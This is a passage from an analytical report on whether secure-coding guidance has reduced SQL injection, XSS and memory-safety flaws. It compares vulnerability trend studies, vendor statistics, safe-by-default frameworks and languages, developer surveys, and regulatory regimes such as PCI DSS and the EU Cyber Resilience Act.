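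Researchers could also apply Boogerd and Moonen's method without a company's cooperation, because many open-source projects publish the code changes that fix their CVEs. They could check whether the lines that developers changed had broken CERT rules more often than similar lines elsewhere in the same project. They could then compare the results with SEI CERT's likelihood ratings to see whether the rules it considers most dangerous really are.

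## Vulnerability trends in deployed software and the effect of safe defaults

If security guidance has worked on a large scale, the flaws it warns about should have become rarer in the software people use. SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS) make a good test, because OWASP has warned developers about both since its first Top 10 in 2003 and both have simple remedies. Whether researchers find a decline depends heavily on whether they use the total number of vulnerabilities or divide it by the amount of software.

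### Flat counts and falling density

Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012), in *Have things changed now?*, analysed 39,081 records from 1998 to 2009 in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated version of the CVE catalogue. They identified 5,413 XSS and 4,825 SQL injection vulnerabilities. They expected the yearly numbers to rise steeply as people learned the attacks, then fall as developers adopted the remedies. The numbers rose between 2004 and 2006 but did not then fall, and in 2009 they were about the same as in 2006.

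To test whether developers had eliminated the easy flaws and only subtle ones were left, the researchers collected published attack texts for 2,632 vulnerabilities. They classed an attack as complex if it contained a trick for getting past a filter, such as writing `<ScRiPt>` in mixed case. Most attacks were simple, which suggests that most of the vulnerable programs had no defence rather than a weak one. However, many published attacks only mark the place where the malicious text goes, as in `file=[XSS]`. The method would class these as simple even if a real attack needed a trick.

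Scholte and colleagues conclude that, despite the efforts of OWASP and others, developers either didn't know about these flaws or couldn't prevent them. But their data could also mean that individual applications were becoming safer. The reports came from a growing number of applications, most of which had only one, and the number with several reports had fallen slightly since 2006. If the number of web applications doubled while each became half as likely to have a reported flaw, the total would stay flat. The researchers didn't know how many web applications existed, so they couldn't calculate a rate.

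Reports also lag behind the code. In the ten open-source applications with the most reports, SQL injection flaws present since the first release took an average of 2 years to be reported, and such XSS flaws took 4.3 years. Some XSS reports from 2009 are therefore better evidence of how people wrote software in 2005 than in 2009.

Doyle and Walden measured a vulnerability rate in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*. They ran the same static analysis tool on weekly snapshots, from 2006 to 2010, of 14 popular open-source PHP applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia.

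| All 14 applications | 2006 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 684,654 | 1,182,917 | +73% |
| Vulnerabilities flagged | 19,253 | 23,613 | +23% |
| Flagged per 1,000 lines | 28.12 | 19.96 | −29% |
| Types in the OWASP Top 10, per 1,000 lines | 21.5 | 14.7 | −32% |
| Other types, per 1,000 lines | 6.6 | 5.3 | −20% |

(The last two rows are worked out from the paper's counts.)

The number of vulnerabilities in these applications rose by 23%, but their density, meaning the number relative to the amount of code, fell by 29%. Density is the better measure of how carefully people write code, though the total still matters because an attacker needs only one flaw.

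The types of flaw on OWASP's list declined more than the others, as we would expect if the list had helped. This is weak evidence, though, because SQL injection and XSS were both on the list, yet the number of SQL injection flaws fell while the number of XSS flaws rose. Many of the new XSS flaws appeared when developers adapted two applications, phpMyAdmin and po, for other languages. These two applications dominate the totals. Without them, flaw density fell 24%, from 11.12 to 8.43.

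Vulnerability density fell in eight applications and rose in six. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the 14 would improve by chance about 40% of the time. When Doyle and Walden checked the tool's findings by hand in two applications, 18% were false alarms.

The study also recorded whether each project published security resources, including documentation on secure coding. The application with the highest density, po, had such documentation, and its density rose from 202 to 206. Achievo, which had the lowest density, had no security resources, and its density rose from 2.1 to 2.7. Across all 14 applications, a score based on these resources did not significantly predict the change in density between 2006 and 2010. With so few projects, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

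### Veracode's pass rate

The longest series of more recent figures comes from Veracode, a company that scans its customers' applications for flaws. An application passes Veracode's OWASP test if the scan finds none of the flaw types on the OWASP Top 10. Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) reports that the share of applications passing rose from 32% to 52% in five years. Its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) reports that the share fell to 50%.

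In IT Brew's *Despite a failing grade, application security is increasingly passing ‘Top 10’ tests* (2025), Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal compares the improvement in application security to a child who has always got Fs and now gets a C-minus. But Veracode's reports from the intervening years don't show a steady improvement. *State of Software Security 2023* (2023) found OWASP Top 10 flaws in 69.7% of applications, and *State of Software Security 2024* (2024) found them in about 70%.

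| Edition | Share passing | Scans used |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 23% | First scan of each application |
| 2019 | 32% | First scan of each application |
| 2023 | About 30% | Latest scan |
| 2024 | About 30% | Latest scans, all types |
| 2025 | 52% | All types |
| 2026 | 50% | All types |

The whole gain appears between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Hundreds of thousands of applications are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so a change in measurement is a more plausible explanation.

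The 32% pass rate comes from Veracode's *State of Software Security Volume 10* (2019), which used the first scan, before customers had fixed what it found. The 2025 edition says its long-term comparison uses only static analysis. However, its 52.3% pass rate is exactly 100% minus the 47.7% of applications that failed when Veracode combined all types of scan. The chart for static analysis alone appears to show 68.6% failing, which would mean about 31% passed, almost the same share as in 2019.

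The definition of failure may also have changed. In the 2025 edition, 70% of applications had flaws in third-party code, such as open-source libraries. The OWASP list then in use, from 2021, has a category for vulnerable and outdated components. If every such flaw counted, at least 70% of applications should have failed, but only 48% did. Either Veracode left many of these flaws out of its OWASP figure, or the two percentages cover different sets of applications. The rise in the pass rate from 32% to 52% is therefore poor evidence of progress.

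The evidence of improvement is stronger for severe flaws. The share of applications in which static analysis found a high-severity flaw has halved since 2016, to about 16%. The comparison uses static analysis throughout, but the customers and their applications have changed.

Veracode's figures can also improve because companies divide their software differently. According to the 2023 edition, customers increasingly build microservices, which are small programs that work together as one product. If a company splits an application with a single flaw into ten services, one service still fails, but the company's pass rate rises from 0% to 90% even though nobody has fixed the flaw.

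The share of applications with a listed flaw can also change when OWASP revises its list. It jumped at the end of 2021, when Veracode switched to the new Top 10. In its 2018 report, Veracode named an earlier revision as a possible reason the pass rate had fallen for a third year in a row. The 2026 figures still use the 2021 list, so the next switch could produce another jump.

Veracode's customers are not typical either, because they pay to have their software tested. The 2024 edition acknowledges that organisations without regular scanning probably have more flaws. The reports also promote the company's products, and the 2026 edition ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Veracode therefore has an interest in both bad news, which shows that customers need its products, and good news, which shows that the products work.

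Veracode's commercial interest matters most when it explains its results. In the 2025 edition, teams that used its training product fixed half of their flaws within 5 months, compared with 12.6 months for other teams. The report presents this as evidence for training, but teams that choose training may already care more about security, like the teams that completed the checklist in Šmarjov's study.

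Veracode attributes the higher pass rate partly to new laws in the United States and Europe and partly to company policies based on the OWASP list. If it's right about the policies, the list has had a direct effect. But the report does not compare customers with and without an OWASP-based policy. The 2019 edition reports that customers fixed 60.7% of flaws on the OWASP list and 56.0% of all flaws. They may have prioritized the listed flaws, or those flaws may have been more serious. Customers fixed 75.7% of the most severe flaws, so severity seems to matter much more than being on the list.

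### Why a flaw can stay at the top of a list

In the 2025 edition of the CWE Top 25, MITRE's ranking of the most dangerous types of software weakness, XSS was first and SQL injection second. Such rankings show how common a weakness is compared with others, not whether software is getting safer. The persistence of XSS and SQL injection on these lists therefore doesn't prove that security guidance has failed, though people often cite it as proof.

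MITRE's formula makes this clear. It gives each type of weakness a frequency score:

`frequency = (its count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)`

The ranking multiplies each weakness's scaled frequency by its average severity, which is scaled in a similar way. The most common weakness always has a frequency score of 1, however rare it is. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 XSS vulnerabilities and 4,000 SQL injection vulnerabilities one year, and 1,000 and 400 some years later. If the lowest count is close to zero, the frequency scores are about 1 and 0.4 in both years. Developers would have prevented 90% of these flaws without changing the ranking.

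The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. MITRE based the 2025 ranking on 39,080 CVE records from one year, almost exactly as many as Scholte and colleagues had for twelve years. But there is far more software than in 2009, more people look for flaws, and more organisations can add records to the catalogue, so the totals could be this high even if software had become much safer per line of code.

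In OWASP's ranking, by contrast, injection fell from first in 2017 to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. The ranking understates the decline, because OWASP merged XSS into the injection category in 2021. OWASP works largely from tests of applications, while MITRE counts public vulnerability records. Many of those records concern small products such as WordPress plug-ins, whose developers usually have to make each piece of output safe by hand. SQL injection and XSS could therefore be getting rarer in well-maintained applications while remaining the most common entries in the public records.

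New developers can also keep a flaw common even if guidance works. Wysopal estimates that people typically spend 10 to 15 years as developers, so roughly one in ten is new each year. If newcomers make a mistake until they learn better, it will persist at a steady rate, though that rate might be much higher without the guidance. A falling trend would not prove that guidance worked either, because something else could have made the mistake harder to make.

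### Three ways to remove a mistake

Microsoft's *Fixing the script* (2026) argues that XSS remains common because many defences treat symptoms instead of causes, not because developers are unaware of it. If so, another awareness campaign will achieve little. Safe defaults such as parameterized queries, automatic escaping and typed HTML interfaces remove the opportunity to make such mistakes, but they differ in how much the developer must remember.

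A parameterized query fixes the structure of a database command before the visitor's text arrives. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?`, which the database parses as a request for the rows in which the name equals one value. The program then sends the visitor's text as that value. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a user with that exact name.

Developers who use parameterized queries don't have to find and neutralise every dangerous character. But most database libraries also accept a command pasted together from pieces of text, so developers still have to choose the parameterized form.

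*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) shows how this weakness can spread through a program. Suppose a developer writes a function called `getWidgetsBy(criterion)`, which inserts its input into a database command. The function is safe only if nobody passes it text from a visitor, but developers on other teams may call it from hundreds of places without knowing this. Even if the function's author has read every OWASP guide, the program's safety depends on all the callers. A stricter library can prevent this by accepting a command only if its text is fixed in the source code.

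Automatic escaping makes the framework responsible for encoding output. A developer writes a template such as `<p>Hello {{ name }}</p>`, and the framework changes each `<` in the name to `&lt;` when it inserts the name. Developers can't forget this step because it happens by default. They have to turn it off explicitly, which also makes exceptions easier for a reviewer to find.

The right way to handle text from a visitor depends on where it goes in the page. A visitor who supplies the address for a link can enter `javascript:alert(1)`, which contains no angle brackets to escape but runs as code when someone clicks the link. Some frameworks detect the context and block such addresses, while simpler ones escape the same characters everywhere and let these addresses through.

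Django, a popular web framework, made automatic escaping the default in 2008, and Ruby on Rails followed in 2010. Scholte and colleagues' data end in 2009, just as this protection was starting to spread, so their study is a fair test of a period when developers had guidance but mostly lacked the default.

The typed HTML interface is the strictest of the three. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe the version that Google uses for code that runs in the browser. Their example is a search page that repeats the visitor's search term with this line:

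`keyword.innerHTML = untrustedInput;`

The browser treats anything assigned to `innerHTML` as HTML, including any script in the search term. Google changed its compiler, the program that checks and converts code before release, to reject lines that assign to `innerHTML`. Developers have to use a replacement function that accepts only a special type of value marking HTML as safe. Only a small set of approved functions, which escape or check their input, can create such a value. If the program compiles, all HTML passed to the replacement function has gone through one of these approved functions.

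A developer who knows nothing about XSS gets an error message within seconds. Google's engineers can't add code with compilation errors to the company's shared repository, so they can't ignore the message. Engineers can request an exemption for unusual cases that the safe functions don't cover, and a security expert reviews the request.

A safe option that developers have to choose, like Spring's password storage in the student experiments, works only if they remember to use it. A safe default works even if they forget, and a compiler check works even when they would rather do something else.

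### Results at Google

Google introduced the typed interface throughout its JavaScript and TypeScript code, which tens of thousands of engineers write. Wang and colleagues sorted the dangerous browser functions into five groups and created six safe types to cover them. After more than two years, they reported that the approach had contributed significantly to reducing XSS and that engineers rarely needed exemptions.

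Google also helped to develop Trusted Types, a browser feature that applies the same idea while a page is running. The browser refuses plain text wherever that text could become code. According to PortSwigger, a web security company, Google applied Trusted Types to more than 130 services in two years. Google's Krzysztof Kotowicz told PortSwigger that static analysis might miss over 60% of the XSS flaws that arise in browser code. A team that follows its checklist by running a static scanner and fixing whatever it flags could therefore leave most of these flaws in place.

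Kern writes that safe defaults have nearly eliminated XSS and SQL injection at Google, and that developer education and looking for bugs afterwards had not reduced them enough. All these reports come from people who designed or promoted the defaults. Google also introduced several other protections over the same decade, including rules that tell browsers which scripts to run, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. The typed interface covered all of the company's browser code, which left no similar Google products without it to compare against.

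Still, the explanation is more convincing than the corresponding one for checklists, because we can check the mechanism directly. A dangerous line cannot reach users if the compiler rejects it, but we have to guess what a developer does after reading a warning about it.

A shared default can also fail for everyone at once. Acunetix's *Are you sure that your website is safe from Cross-site Scripting* describes how a developer removed part of a safety check from Closure, a Google code library, in September 2018. The reviewers didn't notice that this created a cross-site scripting flaw, which left Google Search vulnerable for five months. After an outside researcher reported the flaw, Google fixed it by reversing that one change. If hundreds of teams had each written their own check, no single mistake would have affected them all, but each team would have had to find and fix its own mistakes.

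Most companies can't copy Google's approach in full. Google has one repository and one set of build tools, so a small group can change the rules for everyone. A company with twenty products in five languages has no single place to do this and depends on the defaults in the frameworks it uses. That may be one reason XSS is still common. Google (2025), in the announcement for a talk about its protections, called it the dominant type of flaw that attackers exploit on the web.

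### Memory-safe languages

Safe defaults can also be part of a programming language. C lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Many of the CERT rules are meant to prevent these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Go and Rust prevent most such errors automatically. For example, if a program tries to read item 50 in a list of 42, the language stops the operation instead of returning whatever is stored past the end of the list.

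Kern gives an example in which a careful C programmer still fails. A function adds two numbers to find a position in an array of 42 items. It checks that neither number is negative, adds them, and checks that the sum is at least 0 and less than 42. This looks like a model answer to a checklist item about validating input.

But an integer in C has a maximum size. If one of the numbers is the largest possible integer and the other is 2, the sum is too large and typically wraps around to a negative number. The check for a negative sum is meant to catch this, but the C standard lets the compiler assume that such an overflow never happens. Without overflow, two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum, so the compiler can delete the check as unnecessary. Kern confirmed that a current version of GCC, a widely used compiler, does this. The program then reads memory far outside the array, even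 though the programmer wrote the right check. CERT has a separate rule against integer overflow, but the programmer has to realise that it applies here.

The best evidence on memory-safe languages comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. In 2019, memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The Android team then began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, particularly Rust. In November 2025, Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20%.

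The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't fall just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. The team didn't have to rewrite all its old code, because most memory vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Using a safer language for new work therefore has a large effect within a few years. CERT's rules for C had been available for more than a decade when this decline began.

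By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the Android team had found one potential memory vulnerability, which it caught before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

The comparison is imperfect because the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and the two languages may be used for different jobs. An estimate from a single vulnerability is also imprecise, but even at 5.6 vulnerabilities, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, the density would be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. Newer code or more careful programmers could hardly explain a difference that large. None of the comparisons between teams with and without a checklist found a difference close to that size.

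Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe` and perform operations in it that the compiler can't check, which some low-level software requires. Because these blocks are marked, reviewers know where to look, as with Google's exemptions for HTML. A checklist item about memory errors applies to almost every line of a C program but only to a small part of a typical Rust program.

### Did the lists teach the people who built the defaults?

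Written guidance could still have a large effect even if ordinary developers never read it. Framework authors had to know that these mistakes were common and how to prevent them before they could build in the protection. If they learned this from OWASP or CERT, the lists deserve some credit for the defaults.

Django's password storage is a documented case. The framework offers several storage methods, including scrypt, which deliberately makes each password guess slow. In version 5.1, released in 2024, Django's developers raised one of scrypt's settings from 1 to 5 "to follow OWASP recommendations", according to the release notes. The change makes each guess take about five times as much computation.

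Any site that uses scrypt through Django gets the stronger setting when it upgrades, unless its developers have chosen their own. The OWASP recommendation can therefore reduce harm without each team having to learn about it, adopt it and carry it out. This is a modest example, though, because the change affects only sites whose developers selected scrypt, which isn't Django's default, and OWASP recommended a stronger setting for a protection that already existed.

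Guidance has also influenced tools. Clang-Tidy, a free program that checks C and C++ code, includes checks named after the CERT rules they enforce. Programmers can use these checks without reading the CERT standard, but someone has to turn them on.

The evidence that checklists influenced the most important defaults is weaker. Wang and colleagues mention on their first page that XSS is on the OWASP Top 10, and Kern points out that Safe Coding prevents the kinds of error behind most of the CWE Top 25. The lists helped explain why the work mattered, and they may have helped engineers persuade managers to fund it. But Google already knew about XSS, because it had paid outside researchers millions of dollars for reports of XSS flaws in its own products. Wang and colleagues decided which browser functions to restrict by going through the technical specifications for HTML and the browser.

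Parameterized queries are an even clearer exception. Java has had them since 1997, four years before OWASP was founded and a year before the first well-known public description of SQL injection. OWASP can't have inspired them, but it may have persuaded developers to use them. That would be a real achievement, but the trend data can't show whether it happened.

Researchers could study how often guidance affects software through framework authors by searching the public discussions in which open-source projects decide on security changes. They could record whether participants cite a checklist, a vulnerability report, a research paper or another framework, and whether they do so before or after someone proposes the change. A citation that comes before the proposal would be better evidence of influence than one added later to justify the decision. Nobody appears to have done this systematically.

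Even if the lists inspired every safe default, some of their items can't become defaults. The main example is broken access control, which leads the 2025 OWASP Top 10. A framework can refuse access until a developer grants it, much as a platform for AI agents could block payments until a person approves them. But someone still has to decide whether a nurse should be able to read the records of patients on another ward, and then check that the software enforces that decision on every page. A checklist can remind them to do so. As defaults prevent more of the mechanical mistakes, flaws that depend on such decisions will make up a larger share of those that remain.

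## Why teams adopt or ignore voluntary guidance

A checklist can help only if someone on the team opens it, and many teams don't seem to have one. For *Secure coding in organisations*, Ryan (2024) surveyed developers around the world and got answers from 1,048 people who write code frequently. When asked which secure coding standards they were aware of in their organisation or team, 304 (29%) answered "None" and 212 answered "Not applicable". The table shows how many people named some of the standards.

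| Standard or initiative | People | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 78 | The payment-card industry's security standard |
| FIPS 140-2 | 43 | A US government standard for encryption products |
| Common Criteria | 37 | A certification scheme that governments use when buying products |
| Top 10 Secure Coding Practices | 33 | CERT's short list of general principles |
| Security Development Lifecycle | 29 | Microsoft's process for building secure software |
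| SAMM | 2 | OWASP's model for assessing a whole security programme |

Customers or card companies can require any of the top three, while guidance that developers are free to ignore ranks lower. But SAMM is meant for people who run security programmes, so we can't infer from its two mentions how many developers know the OWASP Top 10. The 29% for "None" may also be too high, because the question had no "I don't know" option. Eighteen people wrote that answer in, and others who were unsure may have chosen "None".

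Only 184 people said their organisation or team had a written secure coding policy. Ryan also asked about 12 security activities that are common at large companies, such as static analysis and penetration testing. The median was six among the 962 people who passed all the attention and programming checks. Forty-five reported none and 23 reported all 12.

Developers on open-source projects that emphasize security report using security practices much more. In *Surveying Security Practice Adherence in Software Development*, Morrison, Williams and Smith surveyed developers from 11 such projects about 13 practices. For each practice, at least one respondent reported using it daily, and applying secure coding standards was among the most common daily practices. However, only 31 people responded, fewer than 2% of those invited.

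### Why surveys overstate use

People who care about security are more likely to answer a survey about it. If 20% of developers follow a checklist and they are three times as likely to respond as other developers, 43% of the responses (0.6 / 1.4) will come from people who follow it, even if everyone answers truthfully.

Respondents also want to look conscientious, and the questions let them rate themselves generously. One of the 21 professionals Ryan interviewed thought every developer in the world would say yes if asked whether they tried to code securely. Some of the others believed their code was secure because they followed a single piece of advice, such as using a modern programming language. Another interviewee thought managers would say they cared about security but didn't actually care.

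Ryan tried to look beyond such answers by asking how much time people spent on security. Even among those whose teams did all twelve activities, 59% spent less than two hours a week on it. (Ryan reports 55% for all respondents, but that can't be right, because the share was at least 59% at every level of activity. The breakdown implies about 83%.) Ryan suspects that some of these teams do the minimum needed to comply. Their tools and specialists may instead handle most of the security work, and Ryan acknowledges that the time spent may be appropriate.

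Self-reports can also understate what developers do. In interviews for *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018), some developers said they did nothing about security, then described secure practices when the researchers asked more specific questions. A developer whose framework escapes output automatically may not think of this as following guidance. Still, most biases in self-reports push the numbers up, so the low figures in Ryan's survey are probably real.

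Researchers who work inside a company can avoid some of these problems. *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*, a University of South Florida project, placed researchers in software companies as developers, security analysts and observers. They found that small organisations had no standard security practices and that managers often valued productivity over the ability to build secure software.

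### Why teams ignore guidance

Assal and Chiasson interviewed 13 developers about 15 teams, each at a different North American company. Six teams considered security in most stages of development, and nine barely considered it or ignored it. Those nine included all seven teams that built web applications, which the OWASP Top 10 covers. Fifteen teams are too few to estimate how common neglect is, but the interviews help explain why it happens.

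One reason teams ignore voluntary guidance is that nobody rewards security work. Developers told Assal and Chiasson that their companies blamed them for features that didn't work but not for vulnerabilities. One had recently taken a course on web security and experimented with testing tools, but didn't use them at work because security wasn't much of a priority there. Another described writing a security test as a way to be "the hero of the day".

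Several of Ryan's interviewees immediately named lack of time as the biggest barrier to secure coding. One was using a critical application that had no authentication because of the rush to finish the work. A vice president said that his company would release code on schedule whatever happened and accept the risk. A checklist adds work for a team that already can't finish what it has, and nobody sees the breaches it prevents.

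Responsibility is often unclear as well. Some developers left security to testers, but one team's testers had never reported a security bug. *Survey Uncovers Depth of Open Source Software Insecurity* describes a survey of 550 software professionals by Snyk, a security company, and the Linux Foundation. Among respondents without an open-source security policy, 30% said nobody on their team was directly addressing open-source security.

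Shortcomings in the guidance itself are part of the reason teams ignore it. In *Developers Need Support, Too*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues examined 19 security guides that developers might find online, including two each from OWASP and the Software Engineering Institute. Only five contained code that a developer could use directly, and neither OWASP guide was among them. None of the guides had exercises. Most of those with a known date had been updated within two years, but a Microsoft guide to web applications dated from 2003. The researchers did not test whether developers wrote better code after reading the guides.

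Many of the 137 app developers surveyed in *A Developer-Centric Study Exploring Mobile Application Security Practices and Challenges* (Peruma, Huo and colleagues, 2024) thought that existing learning materials hadn't prepared them to build secure apps. They often turned to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. *Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that code from this site often works but is insecure.

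Even researchers who read OWASP's material can miss some of the guidance it contains. Groner, Svensson and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Software Engineers to Design More Secure Web Applications*, justify writing new guidelines partly by saying that OWASP mostly offers its Top 10, without concrete steps for preventing the flaws. But OWASP's Secure Coding Practices and ASVS contain hundreds of such steps. A developer with half an hour to spare may miss them too.

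Ignoring a checklist can seem reasonable when it is long or fits a team poorly. Assal and Chiasson collected 57 recommendations from well-known sources and condensed them into 12 practices. Some would have required teams to reassign work or hire people they couldn't afford. The sources gave no guidance on which practices a team with few resources should choose, or how many would be enough. Assal and Chiasson suggest a lighter version for such teams, which seems more useful than asking a five-person company to adopt every practice.

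### What gets guidance used

Naming a person can settle who is responsible. One of Ryan's interviewees wanted a security officer attached to the project, and others had learned from enthusiastic colleagues. But a single expert can become a bottleneck. In one of Assal and Chiasson's teams, the only developer with a security background tested the features that colleagues had marked as sensitive. Those colleagues lacked that background and could easily fail to mark a feature that needed testing. Another team's experts were overloaded with reviews. The practices may also stop when the expert leaves.

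Among Morrison and colleagues' 31 respondents, people with training in a practice tended to use it more often. Use was less consistently related to how easy or effective they thought the practice was. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, and teams may train people because they already use the practice. The kind of training probably matters too. One respondent called classroom lectures useless and said that people learn through mentoring and hands-on work. Weir, Rashid and Noble interviewed 12 industry experts for *How to Improve the Security Skills of Mobile App Developers?* (2016) and concluded that there was no consensus on how to get security knowledge to programmers.

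Groner and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment at eight organisations, where researchers ran workshops on possible threats and their consequences. Teams improved their security practices even without specialists. But these organisations had agreed to take part, so their managers were presumably willing to give security some time.

Tools can spare developers from remembering the guidance. One team Assal and Chiasson studied had an in-house tool that would not compile code that broke certain requirements, much like Google's protection against XSS. A developer on the team said that security "sort of comes for free" with it. Ryan describes a study in which two researchers joined a team that paid little attention to security and added automatic checks. The other developers adopted the checks, which caused them no extra work.

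Tools that create more work can lead developers to ignore guidance. One of Ryan's interviewees described teams of six or seven people flooded with automatic security tickets and no specialist to explain them. Some developers suppressed warnings they didn't know how to fix.

Teams may be more likely to use a checklist that has been cut to fit their project, but this is almost untested. Groner and colleagues found that their first draft contained too much information, so they removed or merged some guidelines. They then gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the shorter set and reports of vulnerabilities in five web applications, and asked it to pick the guidelines that would help prevent each vulnerability. Three evaluators, one of them an author of the paper, judged the choices useful. Nobody tested whether developers acted on the selected guidelines.

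In Braz and colleagues' experiment, reviewers did about as well with a 7-item checklist as with a 22-item one, so cutting the list didn't clearly help people who had to complete it. A shorter list may still help if busy teams are more willing to use it. To find out, a company could randomly assign teams to receive either the full list or one cut for their project, make both optional, and count how many teams in each group still use theirs six months later.

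### How the OWASP Top 10 became a card-industry requirement

Managers and customers can also make guidance compulsory. A clear example is PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies backed the first version in December 2004. They enforce it through contracts with banks, which pass the requirements on to shops and payment processors. A business that refuses to comply can be fined or lose the ability to accept cards.

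The first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) told companies to base web applications on secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. The ten flaws it listed for developers to prevent were the entries of the 2004 OWASP Top 10. The card networks had power over these companies, which OWASP's volunteers did not. Version 2.0, from 2010, also named the CERT secure coding guidance as a source of best practice. Version 4.0, from 2022, describes the kinds of attack that software must resist and requires developers to have relevant training every year.

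The standard surely made more people aware of OWASP, and people in Ryan's survey named it more often than any other standard. Its effect on software is much less clear. From mid-2008, companies had to either have their public web applications reviewed for vulnerabilities or install a web application firewall, which tries to block malicious requests. A firewall can stop some attacks but leaves the flaw in the code, so a company that chose one could meet this requirement without changing its code.

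Attackers broke into Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, through SQL injection, one of the flaws on OWASP's list, and stole data from about 130 million cards. Assessors had certified Heartland as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard, and Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies only after the breach became public in 2009. A certified company can still have a flaw that the standard tells developers to prevent, though one failure doesn't show that the standard is useless.

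Many organisations also fall out of compliance between annual assessments. Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it checked in 2016 were fully compliant at an interim review, falling to 27.9% by 2019. These percentages cover the whole standard, including networks and physical access, so a company could fail without any problem in its code.

Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when attackers got in. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because Verizon also found that about 80% of companies failed their interim reviews in 2014. Most breached companies would therefore have been non-compliant even if the standard did nothing. Investigators also know that a breach has happened and keep looking until they find the control that failed. A fair test would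 apply the same scrutiny to similar companies that hadn't been breached. No study appears to have done this, or to have compared vulnerabilities in software before and after its developers came under the standard.

### US attestations and their reversal

The US government tried to use its buying power to get software suppliers to follow secure development practices. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from suppliers that did. NIST, the government's standards institute, set out the practices in its Secure Software Development Framework, which draws on guidance from OWASP, Microsoft and others. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed statement, called an attestation, from each supplier. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final attestation form in March 2024, and agencies began collecting it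 that June for critical software.

A supplier's chief executive or a delegate had to confirm, among other things, that the company protected the systems it built software on and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. In most cases, nobody checked these claims. Signing still carried some risk, because knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter system in which suppliers would send evidence with their attestations and CISA would check it. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026, the budget office also withdrew the general requirement, describing it as "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what assurance to demand and may still use the attestation form.

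It was accurate to call the policy "unproven", because no published evaluation compares software from suppliers that signed attestations with their earlier software or with other suppliers' software. But the government had collected attestations for only about a year and a half, and it cancelled the checks that could have produced better evidence, so the lack of proof is a poor reason to conclude that the policy had failed.

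Suppliers can still face legal trouble for what they claim. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with security flaws and falsely said that its software met cybersecurity standards. The settlement didn't establish liability. The case began with a former employee, who had access to information that a form wouldn't reveal.

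### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA also tried public promises. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and the number later passed 300. Signatories promised to work for a year towards seven goals. They would:

- increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password
- reduce default passwords
- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability
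- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy for people who report vulnerabilities
- publish accurate and timely CVE records
- help customers find evidence of break-ins

The pledge was not legally binding, and each company decided how to show its progress. Some published reports on all seven goals, while others described selected improvements. Amazon's cloud business, one of the original signatories, said that customers turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. This improvement came from making the protection compulsory. Amazon had announced that policy in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, so the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

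CISA did not audit the results, and no outside organisation appears to have checked all the signatories. Outsiders can verify some of the promises, for instance by looking for a disclosure policy or reading a company's CVE records, but they can't easily tell whether a class of vulnerability has become rarer in closed-source code.

Known security failures don't show whether a company kept the pledge, either. Fortinet, a security company and original signatory, disclosed a SQL injection flaw in its web application firewall in July 2025, and attackers soon exploited it. CISA had used SQL injection as an example of a class of flaw that companies could eliminate, but signatories could choose which class to work on and only had to show progress. The pledge also encouraged companies to publish more CVE records, so a company that followed it could look less secure in the statistics.

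### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone furthest towards legal obligation. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

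Most of this doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. Under the Act's timetable, though, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. A rise in reports over the next year would mostly reflect the new duty rather than worse software.

The Act doesn't require developers to follow OWASP or CERT guidance. European standards organisations are writing detailed standards for it, and once the EU has formally recognised them, authorities will presume that products built to those standards meet the corresponding requirements. Practitioners' advice could become a near-obligation if it is included in the standards, much as the Top 10 did through PCI DSS. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products, but some riskier categories,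 such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

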